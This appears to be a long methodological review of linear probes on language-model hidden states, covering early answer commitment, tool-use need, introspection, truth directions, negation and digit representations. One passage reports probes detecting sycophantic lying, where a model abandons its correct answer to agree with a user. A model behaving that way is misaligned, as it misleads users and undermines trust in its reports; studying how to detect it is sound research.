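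Probing for the type of scenario gave the opposite pattern. There were five types, such as a factual error to correct or a concept to define. A probe identified the type with 50.6% balanced accuracy before the reasoning and 33.5% after it. Chance is 20%, and shuffled labels gave about 29%. Mendi and Bent attribute the early success mainly to reading comprehension, since the type is a property of the conversation. If one type nearly always led to speaking, a probe that detected only the type would appear to detect an early decision.

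A researcher who suspects that a probe relies on a specific property can subtract that property's effect from the hidden states. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether Qwen3-4B would solve a programming task. The probe had an AUC of 0.881 over 444 tasks, while prompt length alone gave 0.657. Di Cicco estimated the linear effect of length on every entry of the hidden state, subtracted it and retrained the probe, which lowered the AUC to 0.842. So length explains little of the result. Difficulty may explain much more. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, so a probe that detected only difficulty would predict success without any information about the code to come.

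*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe's accuracy as evidence about the model only to the extent that it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. Many probes pass this test. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes for the capabilities a request needs, using 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat a word-count classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) sorts reasoning steps by type. Its probes beat a text classifier overall, but the classifier was slightly better at identifying steps that break a problem into parts, because these contain stock phrases.

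Passing the test still doesn't show that the model has chosen an answer. The model's hidden states probably encode that Mbappé is a footballer, which word counts don't. A probe would therefore beat a text baseline on the sports questions even if the model had understood the sentence but not yet judged it.

### The best of many layers

Nested cross-validation avoids the inflated score that comes from picking the best layer on the test data. Di Cicco held out a fifth of the tasks, chose the layer by cross-validation on the rest, retrained the probe at that layer and tested it once on the held-out tasks. Over 50 random splits, layer 30 was chosen 16 times, layer 29 13 times, layer 33 8 times, and five other layers 13 times in total. All eight layers had average validation AUCs between 0.873 and 0.878. The overall AUC of 0.881 is therefore reliable, but these results don't show that the information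 peaks at layer 30.

The size of the bias varies. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), choosing the best of twelve layers on the test data raised accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, found an average increase of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191. In 9 of its 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the output only because the researchers had picked it on the test data. A bias of this size hardly matters for an AUC near 1, but it can make it seem that an answer appears in a middle layer and then fades.

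### One reader, two targets

None of these controls addresses the problem that a hidden state just before a candidate's name must help to produce that name. Han and colleagues tested for this by training the same kind of reader twice on the same hidden states, once to predict the imminent mention and once to predict the eventual answer.

Han and colleagues' main task, DecisionDepth, is synthetic. The model has to follow rules to find the right candidate among several, and each candidate appears once in the description, in the same role and at a random place. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, solved 98.7% of 1,040 problems after writing out its reasoning. Han and colleagues kept only correct solutions, so the model's eventual answer was always the correct one. They took the hidden state at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right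 one.

The reader gives each candidate k a score:

score(k) = (R x) · (S a_k)

Here x is the normalised hidden state, a_k is a vector that the same model produces for the candidate's name, and R and S are learned matrices that reduce each vector to four numbers. Each candidate's score is the dot product of x with the direction RᵀS a_k, so the reader is a linear probe with a different direction for each candidate.

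As in the earlier example with five candidates, the two targets need different baselines. With K candidates, these are 1/K for the eventual answer and 1/(K − 1) for the mention, which is always a wrong candidate here. Han and colleagues subtract the matching baseline from each accuracy, averaged over problems because K varies, and then compare:

gap = [accuracy(mention) − 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy(answer) − 1/K]

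For Qwen3.5-4B this is (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70. The table gives baselines in brackets. The figures are medians over three training runs of the reader, so the gaps do not always match the other columns exactly.

| Model and task | Positions | Imminent mention | Eventual answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
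| Llama 3.1 8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

The last row is weaker evidence because it includes positions after the first mention of the right candidate. Han and colleagues used these because this public set of ordering puzzles had only 61 earlier positions.

These states come from the last layer of Qwen3.5-4B, where one would expect information about the next word to dominate, but earlier layers showed the same pattern. At layer 16 the probe predicted neither target, and at layer 20 it already predicted the mention with 90.6% accuracy and the answer with 21.2%.

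The probe could find the answer at other positions. Its accuracy was 85.7% one token before the model wrote the answer in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before, and 18.2%, about chance, sixteen tokens before. A researcher who measured only one token before the answer might take the high accuracy as evidence of a decision, when the model was simply about to write the word.

### Was the reader too weak?

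An accuracy of 0.221 could mean that the answer was hardly present or that the reader could not find it. To distinguish the two, Han and colleagues added the vector of the right candidate to every hidden state and trained the reader again:

| Planted signal | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 0.975 | 0.867 |
| One tenth | 0.317 | 0.289 |
| About one thirtieth | 0.249 | 0.217 |
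| None | 0.221 | 0.240 |

So the reader can detect the answer when it lies along this direction, and any natural signal along it must be weak. But the test is easy, because the planted vector is the same one the reader uses to represent the candidate. The model could store an answer in a form that this reader misses. On the ordering puzzles, the reader did not recover even the one-tenth signal, so its failure to find the answer there is weak evidence that the answer is absent.

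The natural answer signal may also be nonzero. In the 353 states from Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 0.035 above the baseline, which did not meet the threshold Han and colleagues had set in advance. In a larger set of 883 positions, some of them after the first mention of the right candidate, accuracy was 0.045 above the baseline and met the threshold. The two margins are similar, and much of the difference in whether they met the threshold comes from the sample size.

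Another control experiment tested larger probes, but on hidden states from before the reasoning. Accuracy on the training examples rose from 30.0% with the smallest probe to 95.9% with a neural network of 6.3 million weights. On new examples, it stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, close to the baseline of 17.6%. The larger probes used their extra capacity to memorise the training examples, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. This makes it less likely that an answer existed before the reasoning, but it does not show what a larger probe would find just before a mention.

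Finally, Han and colleagues replaced whole hidden states at layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B. Where the model was about to name candidate B, they inserted the state from another point in the same text, where it was about to name candidate C. The model then named C in 70.0% of 397 cases, compared with 8.6% when the inserted state came from a random position. When the state came from just before another mention of B, the model still named B 98.2% of the time, so the replacement itself did not disrupt the model.

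The eventual answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The name the model is about to write can therefore be almost independent of the answer it will give. The swapped state may still have influenced the answer, because the model could attend to all the other tokens and correct itself in the text that followed. Han and colleagues treat the experiment as exploratory and note that a state just before a name is bound to control that name.

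### When the answer dominates

On exam questions, as mentioned earlier, the eventual answer was easier to read than the next mention. Han and colleagues used an attention reader on Qwen3-8B's reasoning about MMLU questions. They tested it at every token where the next option letter, within 64 tokens, differed from the eventual answer. Lift is accuracy minus that of always naming the most common letter. The table gives the average lift over 467 questions:

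| Layer | Imminent mention | Eventual answer |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.230 | 0.628 |
| 31 | 0.173 | 0.576 |

These numbers overstate the contrast somewhat. The eventual answer stays the same throughout a text while the next mention changes, so even the best single letter for each question would predict the next mention only 57.7% of the time. But other checks suggest that the reader picks up the model's own answer. It mostly followed the model's answer even where that answer was wrong, so it was not just solving the questions. At tokens before the model had mentioned any option, the lift was still 0.402. Copying the last letter mentioned would have given a lift of only 0.175.

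For 242 questions, Han and colleagues could compare tokens before and after the first mention of the eventual answer. Accuracy was 73.1% before the mention and 90.0% after it. This is good evidence that Qwen3-8B often leans towards its eventual answer before naming it. It does not show that the answer was already final, since different reasoning could still have led the model to another answer.

Too much changed between the experiments to say why the order reversed:

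| | DecisionDepth | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
| Reasoning | Written as part of the reply | Separate thinking mode |
| Reader | One token | All tokens so far |
| Positions | Just before the first wrong candidate | Up to 64 tokens before another option |
| Solutions kept | Correct only | Correct and wrong |

Han and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task by running Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both tasks with the attention reader. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the imminent mention did not train properly with either model. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 probes reduced their error on the training data. This left them without valid results for the task, so they could not separate the two effects. The failed training is not evidence that the hidden states lack information about the mention, since a simpler reader had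 predicted it almost perfectly from tokens just before it.

On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B showed the same order as Qwen3-8B. At layer 19, the lift was 0.356 higher for the answer than for the mention. This run was exploratory because Han and colleagues relaxed a rule after a training check failed. If the result holds, the choice of model alone does not explain the reversal, because Qwen3.5-4B showed the opposite order on DecisionDepth. The difference in task is a likely explanation. Llama 3.1 8B was at chance on DecisionDepth without written reasoning, so there may have been no answer to read early on, unlike on many exam questions. However, the reader and positions also changed, and the experiments cannot separate their effects from that of the task.

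Han and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which is closer to the models in the early-decoding studies. Just before the first mention of another option, a probe predicted that option with 79.4% accuracy and the eventual answer with 30.3%. But a probe trained on shuffled mentions still reached 42.6%, well above the expected one-third, because models tend to go through the options in order. The researchers therefore did not count this follow-up as support for their main result.

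### Knowing that a tool is needed

Even when a probe clearly finds information about a task, the model may not act on it. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, compared when models need a tool with when they call one. They counted a tool as necessary if the model got a question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. Across four models, need and use did not match on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of questions about common misconceptions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems, while Llama 3.2 3B failed to call it when necessary on 39.0%.

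Linear probes could often predict both need and use, but the two probes' directions at the last token were nearly perpendicular in the late layers. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the cosine between them was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for the misconceptions. A good probe for need would therefore predict the model's behavior poorly. The angle alone does not show that need has no effect on that behavior, since probe directions can differ widely even when the signals they read overlap.

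Cheng and colleagues treat the need probe's output as the model's belief. They find that in most mismatches this output is correct and the action is wrong, which they call a gap between knowing and doing. This conclusion partly follows from the method, because they trained the probe to match the real need, and the more accurate it is, the more mismatches will count as failures to act on knowledge. The arithmetic problems also ranged from single sums to chains of up to 39 terms, so a probe that detected only a problem's length could predict much of the need.

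Steering along the direction for tool use corrected at least 94.5% of the wrong choices in arithmetic for the two models tested. Cheng and colleagues did not steer along the direction for need because, they argue, a belief has no observable output. But counting tool calls after steering along that direction would directly test whether the model uses the information about need.

### A trace the model does not report

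In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B, an open model with public training checkpoints, a list of nine sentences and added a vector to the hidden states of one sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had altered and trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the last token of the prompt.

| Training stage | Probe | Model's answer |
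|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the probe could locate the change almost perfectly while the model's answers were no better than guesses. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on 288 labelled examples and the model was given none. The gap also depended on where the vector was added. When Rubin and colleagues added it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7% and the probe's to 83.1%.

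The probe scored 37.2% even before the network was trained, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. In other networks with random weights, the altered sentence was still detectable 256 tokens after the list, even with no question in the prompt. Attention carries some trace of an earlier change to later tokens whatever the weights are. Running the same probe on an untrained network is therefore a useful control, because any information it can read there does not come from training.

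### A reader that answers in words

Some methods for reading hidden states need no labels for the task. *Committed Before Reasoning* used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The study asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs.

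As a positive control, *Committed Before Reasoning* gave the oracle hidden states from the very words of the recommendation, in 16 runs that recommended walking. Only the question to the oracle varied:

| Question to the oracle | Correct replies |
|---|---|
| What answer is this model going to give? | 2 of 16 |
| What is the model recommending? | 7 of 16 |
| Is the model going to say walk or drive? | 11 of 16 |

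A researcher using the first wording could have concluded that the hidden states did not contain the answer, even though the model was writing it at that moment. A negative result from such a reader is therefore meaningless unless the same wording has passed a positive control.

The third wording forces a choice, so the oracle's bias can affect its reply. Given hidden states from unrelated prompts, it output "drive" in 19 of 23 clear replies, so only a reply of "walk" is informative. Just before the recommendation, the oracle replied "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that recommended walking. It also replied "walk" for five of the eight groups of tokens that contained "drive" or "driving" but not "walk", so it was not merely repeating nearby words.

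But the oracle also said "walk" in five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving. The study suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides this default late in the run. The oracle may equally have detected something that all the runs share, such as the short distance in the question. Comparing these runs with unrelated prompts cannot rule this out. A better baseline would be a similar short-trip question that the model reliably answers with "drive".

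## Transfer tests: one direction across tasks, and answers that need several

Most control experiments test a probe on the same kind of question it was trained on. If a direction represents something general, such as confidence or truth, it should also work on other topics, tasks and wordings.

### Predicting whether the model will be right

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, to compute a direction: the difference between the mean hidden state at the end of questions the model went on to get right and the mean for those it got wrong. The other test sets covered the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, the winners of Olympic gold medals, single arithmetic operations, and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

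One baseline was a text classifier, also trained on trivia, that saw only an external embedding of the question. The other was the confidence that the model itself stated as a percentage. The table gives the range of AUCs over the six models:

| Test questions | Direction from trivia | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
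| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the direction for five of the six models, so the hidden states offered no clear advantage. They did offer one on the new topics, where the direction mostly kept its performance while the classifier got much worse. The direction therefore probably doesn't just detect which trivia topics are easy.

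The ranking transferred better than the cut-off between "right" and "wrong". For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction had an AUC of 0.84 on the city questions, but with the cut-off from trivia it classified only 50.0% of them correctly. A direction fitted on the city questions reached 77.4%. The best layer also varied between tasks, despite the plateau from the middle layers onwards. For Llama 3.3 70B, layer 76 of 80 worked best on trivia but had an AUC of 0.835 on arithmetic, compared with 0.979 at layer 32.

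Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction performs poorly on mathematical reasoning. It worked well for questions such as "What is 531 times 955?", so numbers alone are not the problem. It may have done so by detecting that multiplication is harder than addition. On GSM8K, the models had to give the final number immediately and got only 11% to 44% right. Even a direction fitted on GSM8K classified only 65% to 67% of cases correctly, so poor transfer is only part of the explanation.

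Probes fitted on mathematics can do better. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes on hidden states from before the answer. Averaged over three maths sets, the probes' AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.85 across three Qwen models, compared with 0.63 to 0.72 for a classifier based on word frequencies and 0.61 to 0.73 for question length alone. Lugoloobi and colleagues credit supervised training for the improvement over the earlier study, but that study's mean difference also used right-or-wrong labels. Training on maths problems is a more obvious change, though the models and test sets also differed.

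Their results for GPT-OSS-20B suggest that written reasoning makes success harder to predict in advance. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the linear probe's AUC from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network still reached 0.76 at high effort, so the hidden state before the reasoning contained information about success that a single direction did not capture.

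None of these probes predicts which answer the model will give. Mistral 7B gave the right birth years for Charles Darwin (1809) and Albert Einstein (1879), and both questions scored very high. The score reflects something like confidence, and questions that models answered with "I don't know" scored low.

On yes-no questions, whether the model is right can be unrelated to whether it says "yes". Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for half the questions and the model is equally accurate on both halves. Then half of its right answers are "yes", and so are half of its wrong ones. Knowing which questions the model will get right, without knowing the correct answers, therefore wouldn't help predict its replies better than chance.

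### Truth directions and the word "not"

Research on truth directions instead labels hidden states by whether a statement in the prompt is true. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark read the hidden state at the end of simple statements in LLaMA-2 models. They fitted probes on number comparisons using "larger" and "smaller", such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, these probes were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

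Steering also transferred when Marks and Tegmark took the mean difference between true and false statements about cities and added it to the 13B model's states for false Spanish translations. This moved the model's preference between "TRUE" and "FALSE" 85% of the way to its average for true translations, compared with 33% for a logistic probe's direction. But the mean difference between probable and improbable text, which classified truth poorly, moved it 70% of the way. Successful steering towards "TRUE" is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents truth.

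In a middle layer of the 13B model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the direction for negated versions of the same statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the states also encode how closely two things are associated. Paris and France are closely associated, which goes with truth in "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in "Paris is not in France".

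Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed two directions to explain such failures. One separates true from false statements in general, and the other reverses when the statement contains "not". In simplified form,

h = m + t g + t s p

Here m is an average state, g is the general direction and p is the one that reverses. The number t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while s is +1 without "not" and −1 with it. A mean difference fitted on statements without "not" is 2(g + p). On statements with "not", true and false states differ by 2(g − p). Along g + p, the gap between them is

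(g + p) · 2(g − p) = 2(|g|² − |p|²)

If g and p are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe is at chance on negated statements. If p is longer, the probe ranks them backwards. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels p and leaves only g. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on the general direction and reached 94% accuracy on factual statements, and also on lies in more realistic scenarios.

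*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the balance between the two directions changes with depth. At layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers the general direction dominated.

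A probe trained on statements without "not" behaved as the formula predicts. In layers 4 to 10, its AUC on negated statements was near 0, meaning it ranked almost every true-false pair in the wrong order. It generalised well from the middle layers on. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two-dimensional account describes a transitional stage.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. They compared Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but counted any AUC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a lenient threshold because 0.5 is chance. For medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) again found that negation and a change of text collection caused failures, while a change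 in language style left the truth direction largely intact.

### Harder tasks and new prompts

Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52". At layer 25, it had an average AUC of 0.96 on statements about cities, so arithmetic and geography shared much of a direction. Transfer to harder versions of the same task was worse. A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUC of only 0.57 when the list contained five cities. A probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82, so the hidden states did contain information that the first probe missed.

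Transfer from two arithmetic operations to three gave an AUC below 0.65. This result is harder to interpret, because the model may not have computed the three-step answers at all. With one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three-step equations reached only 0.59. Tasks with more steps also had longer statements, so difficulty was not the only change.

A direction that works across topics can still depend on what the prompt asks. When Poulis and colleagues added the question "Is the following correct?", the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those without it. But transfer between tasks improved when all prompts contained such a question, and the direction from one-step arithmetic then reached a near-perfect AUC on the city statements. Changing the prompt wording also sharply lowered the correlation for Zhang and colleagues' yes-no log-odds readout.

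### Does a shared direction mean a shared representation?

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven question sets to predict whether an answer from Qwen 2.5 7B was correct, using the hidden state at the end of the answer. The probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but there was little or no transfer to or from the biology and mathematics sets. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and probes tended to transfer better when their directions were more similar (correlation 0.59). They conclude that each task has its own "geometry of truth".

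As with the multiple-choice probes, however, the angle between two directions can be misleading. One reason is that hidden states barely vary along most dimensions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, weight the cosine by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. Suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the second, uncorrelated with it, has a standard deviation of 0.01. The directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, so they point almost opposite ways. But their scores have a correlation of 0.995, because the second coordinate varies too little to affect them much.

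In Llama 3.3 70B, this similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is not very surprising, since two probes that give examples nearly the same scores must rank them in nearly the same order.

Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well among five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The same probes had an AUC of only about 0.55 for sycophantic lying, where the model gives up its original answer to agree with the user. In a separate comparison, the AUC for such lies was 0.74 in the base version of the model and 0.62 in the chat version, so later training may have moved the model's representations of these lies further from those of other falsehoods.

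Yet a single probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them. Azizian and colleagues also found that one probe trained on all seven tasks was only slightly worse than separate probes. Poor transfer between two tasks therefore does not rule out a direction that works for both.

A direction that works across tasks may only combine unrelated signals. Suppose the first coordinate shows whether a maths answer is right, while the second stays constant on maths questions, and the two swap roles on trivia. The direction (1, 1) then works for both tasks, although they share no signal. The results of Azizian and colleagues fit this possibility, because adding the weights of the separate probes worked about as well as training on all tasks together.

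A better test leaves the target task out of training. When Azizian and colleagues trained on the six other tasks, performance dropped substantially. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained on more than 40 datasets in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) and found better transfer to new tasks. They took this as support for a universal direction. The greater variety of training data may explain the difference, since it makes the probe rely less on signals specific to one dataset.

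Steering gives some support to the view that joint probes combine separate signals. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised the log-odds of the right answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These effects are tiny, since 0.05 changes the odds by about 5%. Testing on factual questions also favours directions fitted to facts. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, with only the specific ones affecting the output.

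They also extracted five mutually perpendicular directions that each separated true from false statements well in all domains, so the general direction is not unique.

### More than two possible answers

The labels so far had two values. With K possible one-word answers, the model's preferences depend on the differences between K logits. If the last answer serves as the reference, there are K − 1 such differences:

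logit(k) − logit(K) = (u_k − u_K) · z, for k = 1, …, K − 1

All other differences follow by subtraction. For example, the difference between answers 1 and 2 is the difference between 1 and K minus the difference between 2 and K. Four options therefore need three directions and ten digits need nine, unless the unembedding vectors are linearly dependent.

Fewer directions can be enough to find the top answer. Suppose the states for the digits lie in order along a line, so that their score s along one direction equals the digit. If each digit k is given the value ks − k²/2, the right digit has the highest value. At s = 3, the values for 2, 3 and 4 are 4, 4.5 and 4. But this readout cannot show that a model's answer is split between 3 and 7, because the state halfway between them has s = 5 and the readout selects 5.

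A single direction can also score several answers if each has its own token position. The multiple-choice probe in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* scores each option separately this way, and it carried over from science questions to colour copying. This approach doesn't help when the model must produce an answer not listed in the prompt.

### Digits on a circle

Now suppose the states for the ten digits are evenly spaced on a circle, 36 degrees apart. Digit d has the coordinates cos(36° × d) and sin(36° × d):

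| Digit | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 108° | −0.31 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 |

A probe that reads only the cosine gives the same output for 3 and 7, as it does for 1 and 9, 2 and 8, and 4 and 6. The cosine and sine together give the angle, which identifies every digit. However, the point halfway between 3 and 7 lies at 180 degrees, the angle for 5, so these two directions cannot identify every mixture of digits.

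*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* found signs of such a circle in Gemma 2 2B. The model added two three-digit numbers with a sum below 1,000, and the researchers examined the hidden state at the equals sign. In the deeper layers, the states for different hundreds digits formed clusters in a roughly circular layout. The study then compared four probes for the hundreds digit:

- The "linear" probe computes w · h + b and rounds the result to the nearest whole number.
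- The logistic probe has a weight vector w_k for each digit and picks the digit with the largest w_k · h.
- The circular probe computes an angle from two dot products, θ = atan2(w₁ · h, w₂ · h), and converts it to a digit by multiplying by 10/2π.
- The fourth probe is a neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units.

The researchers also trained the probes on additions with larger numbers and tested them on maths solutions that the model wrote in ordinary language. The table shows how often each probe predicted the digit the model was about to write:

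| Probe | Weight vectors applied to h | Simple additions, last layers | Written solutions, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Linear" | 1 | Low | 3% |
| Logistic | 10 | About 92% | 87% |
| Circular | 2 | About 92% | 66% |
| Neural network | 512 | About 92% | 85% |

The study shows that a single direction fails when its score has to equal the digit. This doesn't rule out linear reading in general, because the logistic probe is also linear, with each of its ten scores a dot product with the hidden state. If the digits lie on a perfect circle, the probe can use each digit's coordinates as its weights for that digit. A state for 3 then scores 1 for 3, 0.81 for 2 and 4, and −0.81 for 7.

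The circle explains part of this failure. The sums in the first test had hundreds digits from 2 to 9. If these eight digits lay exactly on the circle, a least-squares fit would give 7 and 9 the same score of 7.75, and 2 and 4 the same score of 3.25. After rounding, only 3, 5, 6 and 8 would be right. Noise in real hidden states would lower the accuracy further. The 3% accuracy on written solutions is below random guessing, perhaps because the new context shifted the states and pushed many scores outside the range of the digits.

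On simple additions, two directions worked as well as ten, which supports the circular account. On written solutions, the circular probe did much worse than the logistic one, so the plane it had learned transferred less well than the larger set of directions.

The study also used probes to predict whether the model's digit was correct. Probes trained on simple additions were about 85% accurate on reasoning written as equations, nearly as good as probes trained on such reasoning. On the solutions written in ordinary language, the best reached 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. The arithmetic probes therefore transfer when the task remains addition, whereas transfer from trivia to word problems was weak.

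### Is one direction enough for yes or no?

Yes-no questions avoid the problem with digits. With two one-word answers, K − 1 is 1, so one direction gives the exact preference at the last layer. There is also evidence that one direction can be enough earlier. Cox and colleagues used a mean difference to predict yes-no answers almost perfectly before the reasoning on two of the four tasks. The dominance of the general truth direction in later layers and the transfer from arithmetic to geography also support this, although those tests concern the truth of a statement in the prompt, not the model's reply.

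Although the model chooses between two answers at the output, earlier layers may not represent that choice along a single direction. When the answer depends on whether two features match, as in the simplified sports example, a linear probe can't read it from a single direction until the model has compared them. The model may also answer "yes" for different reasons in different tasks, and the directions that Cox and colleagues fitted seemed to represent such judgements about the content rather than a stored answer.

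Reversing the question would help show whether a direction represents the judgement or the answer. If a direction fitted on "Is this sentence plausible?" represents the answer "yes", it should still predict "yes" answers when the prompt asks "Is this sentence implausible?". If it represents plausibility, it should rank the answers backwards, with an AUC near 0, as the early-layer truth probe did on statements with "not".
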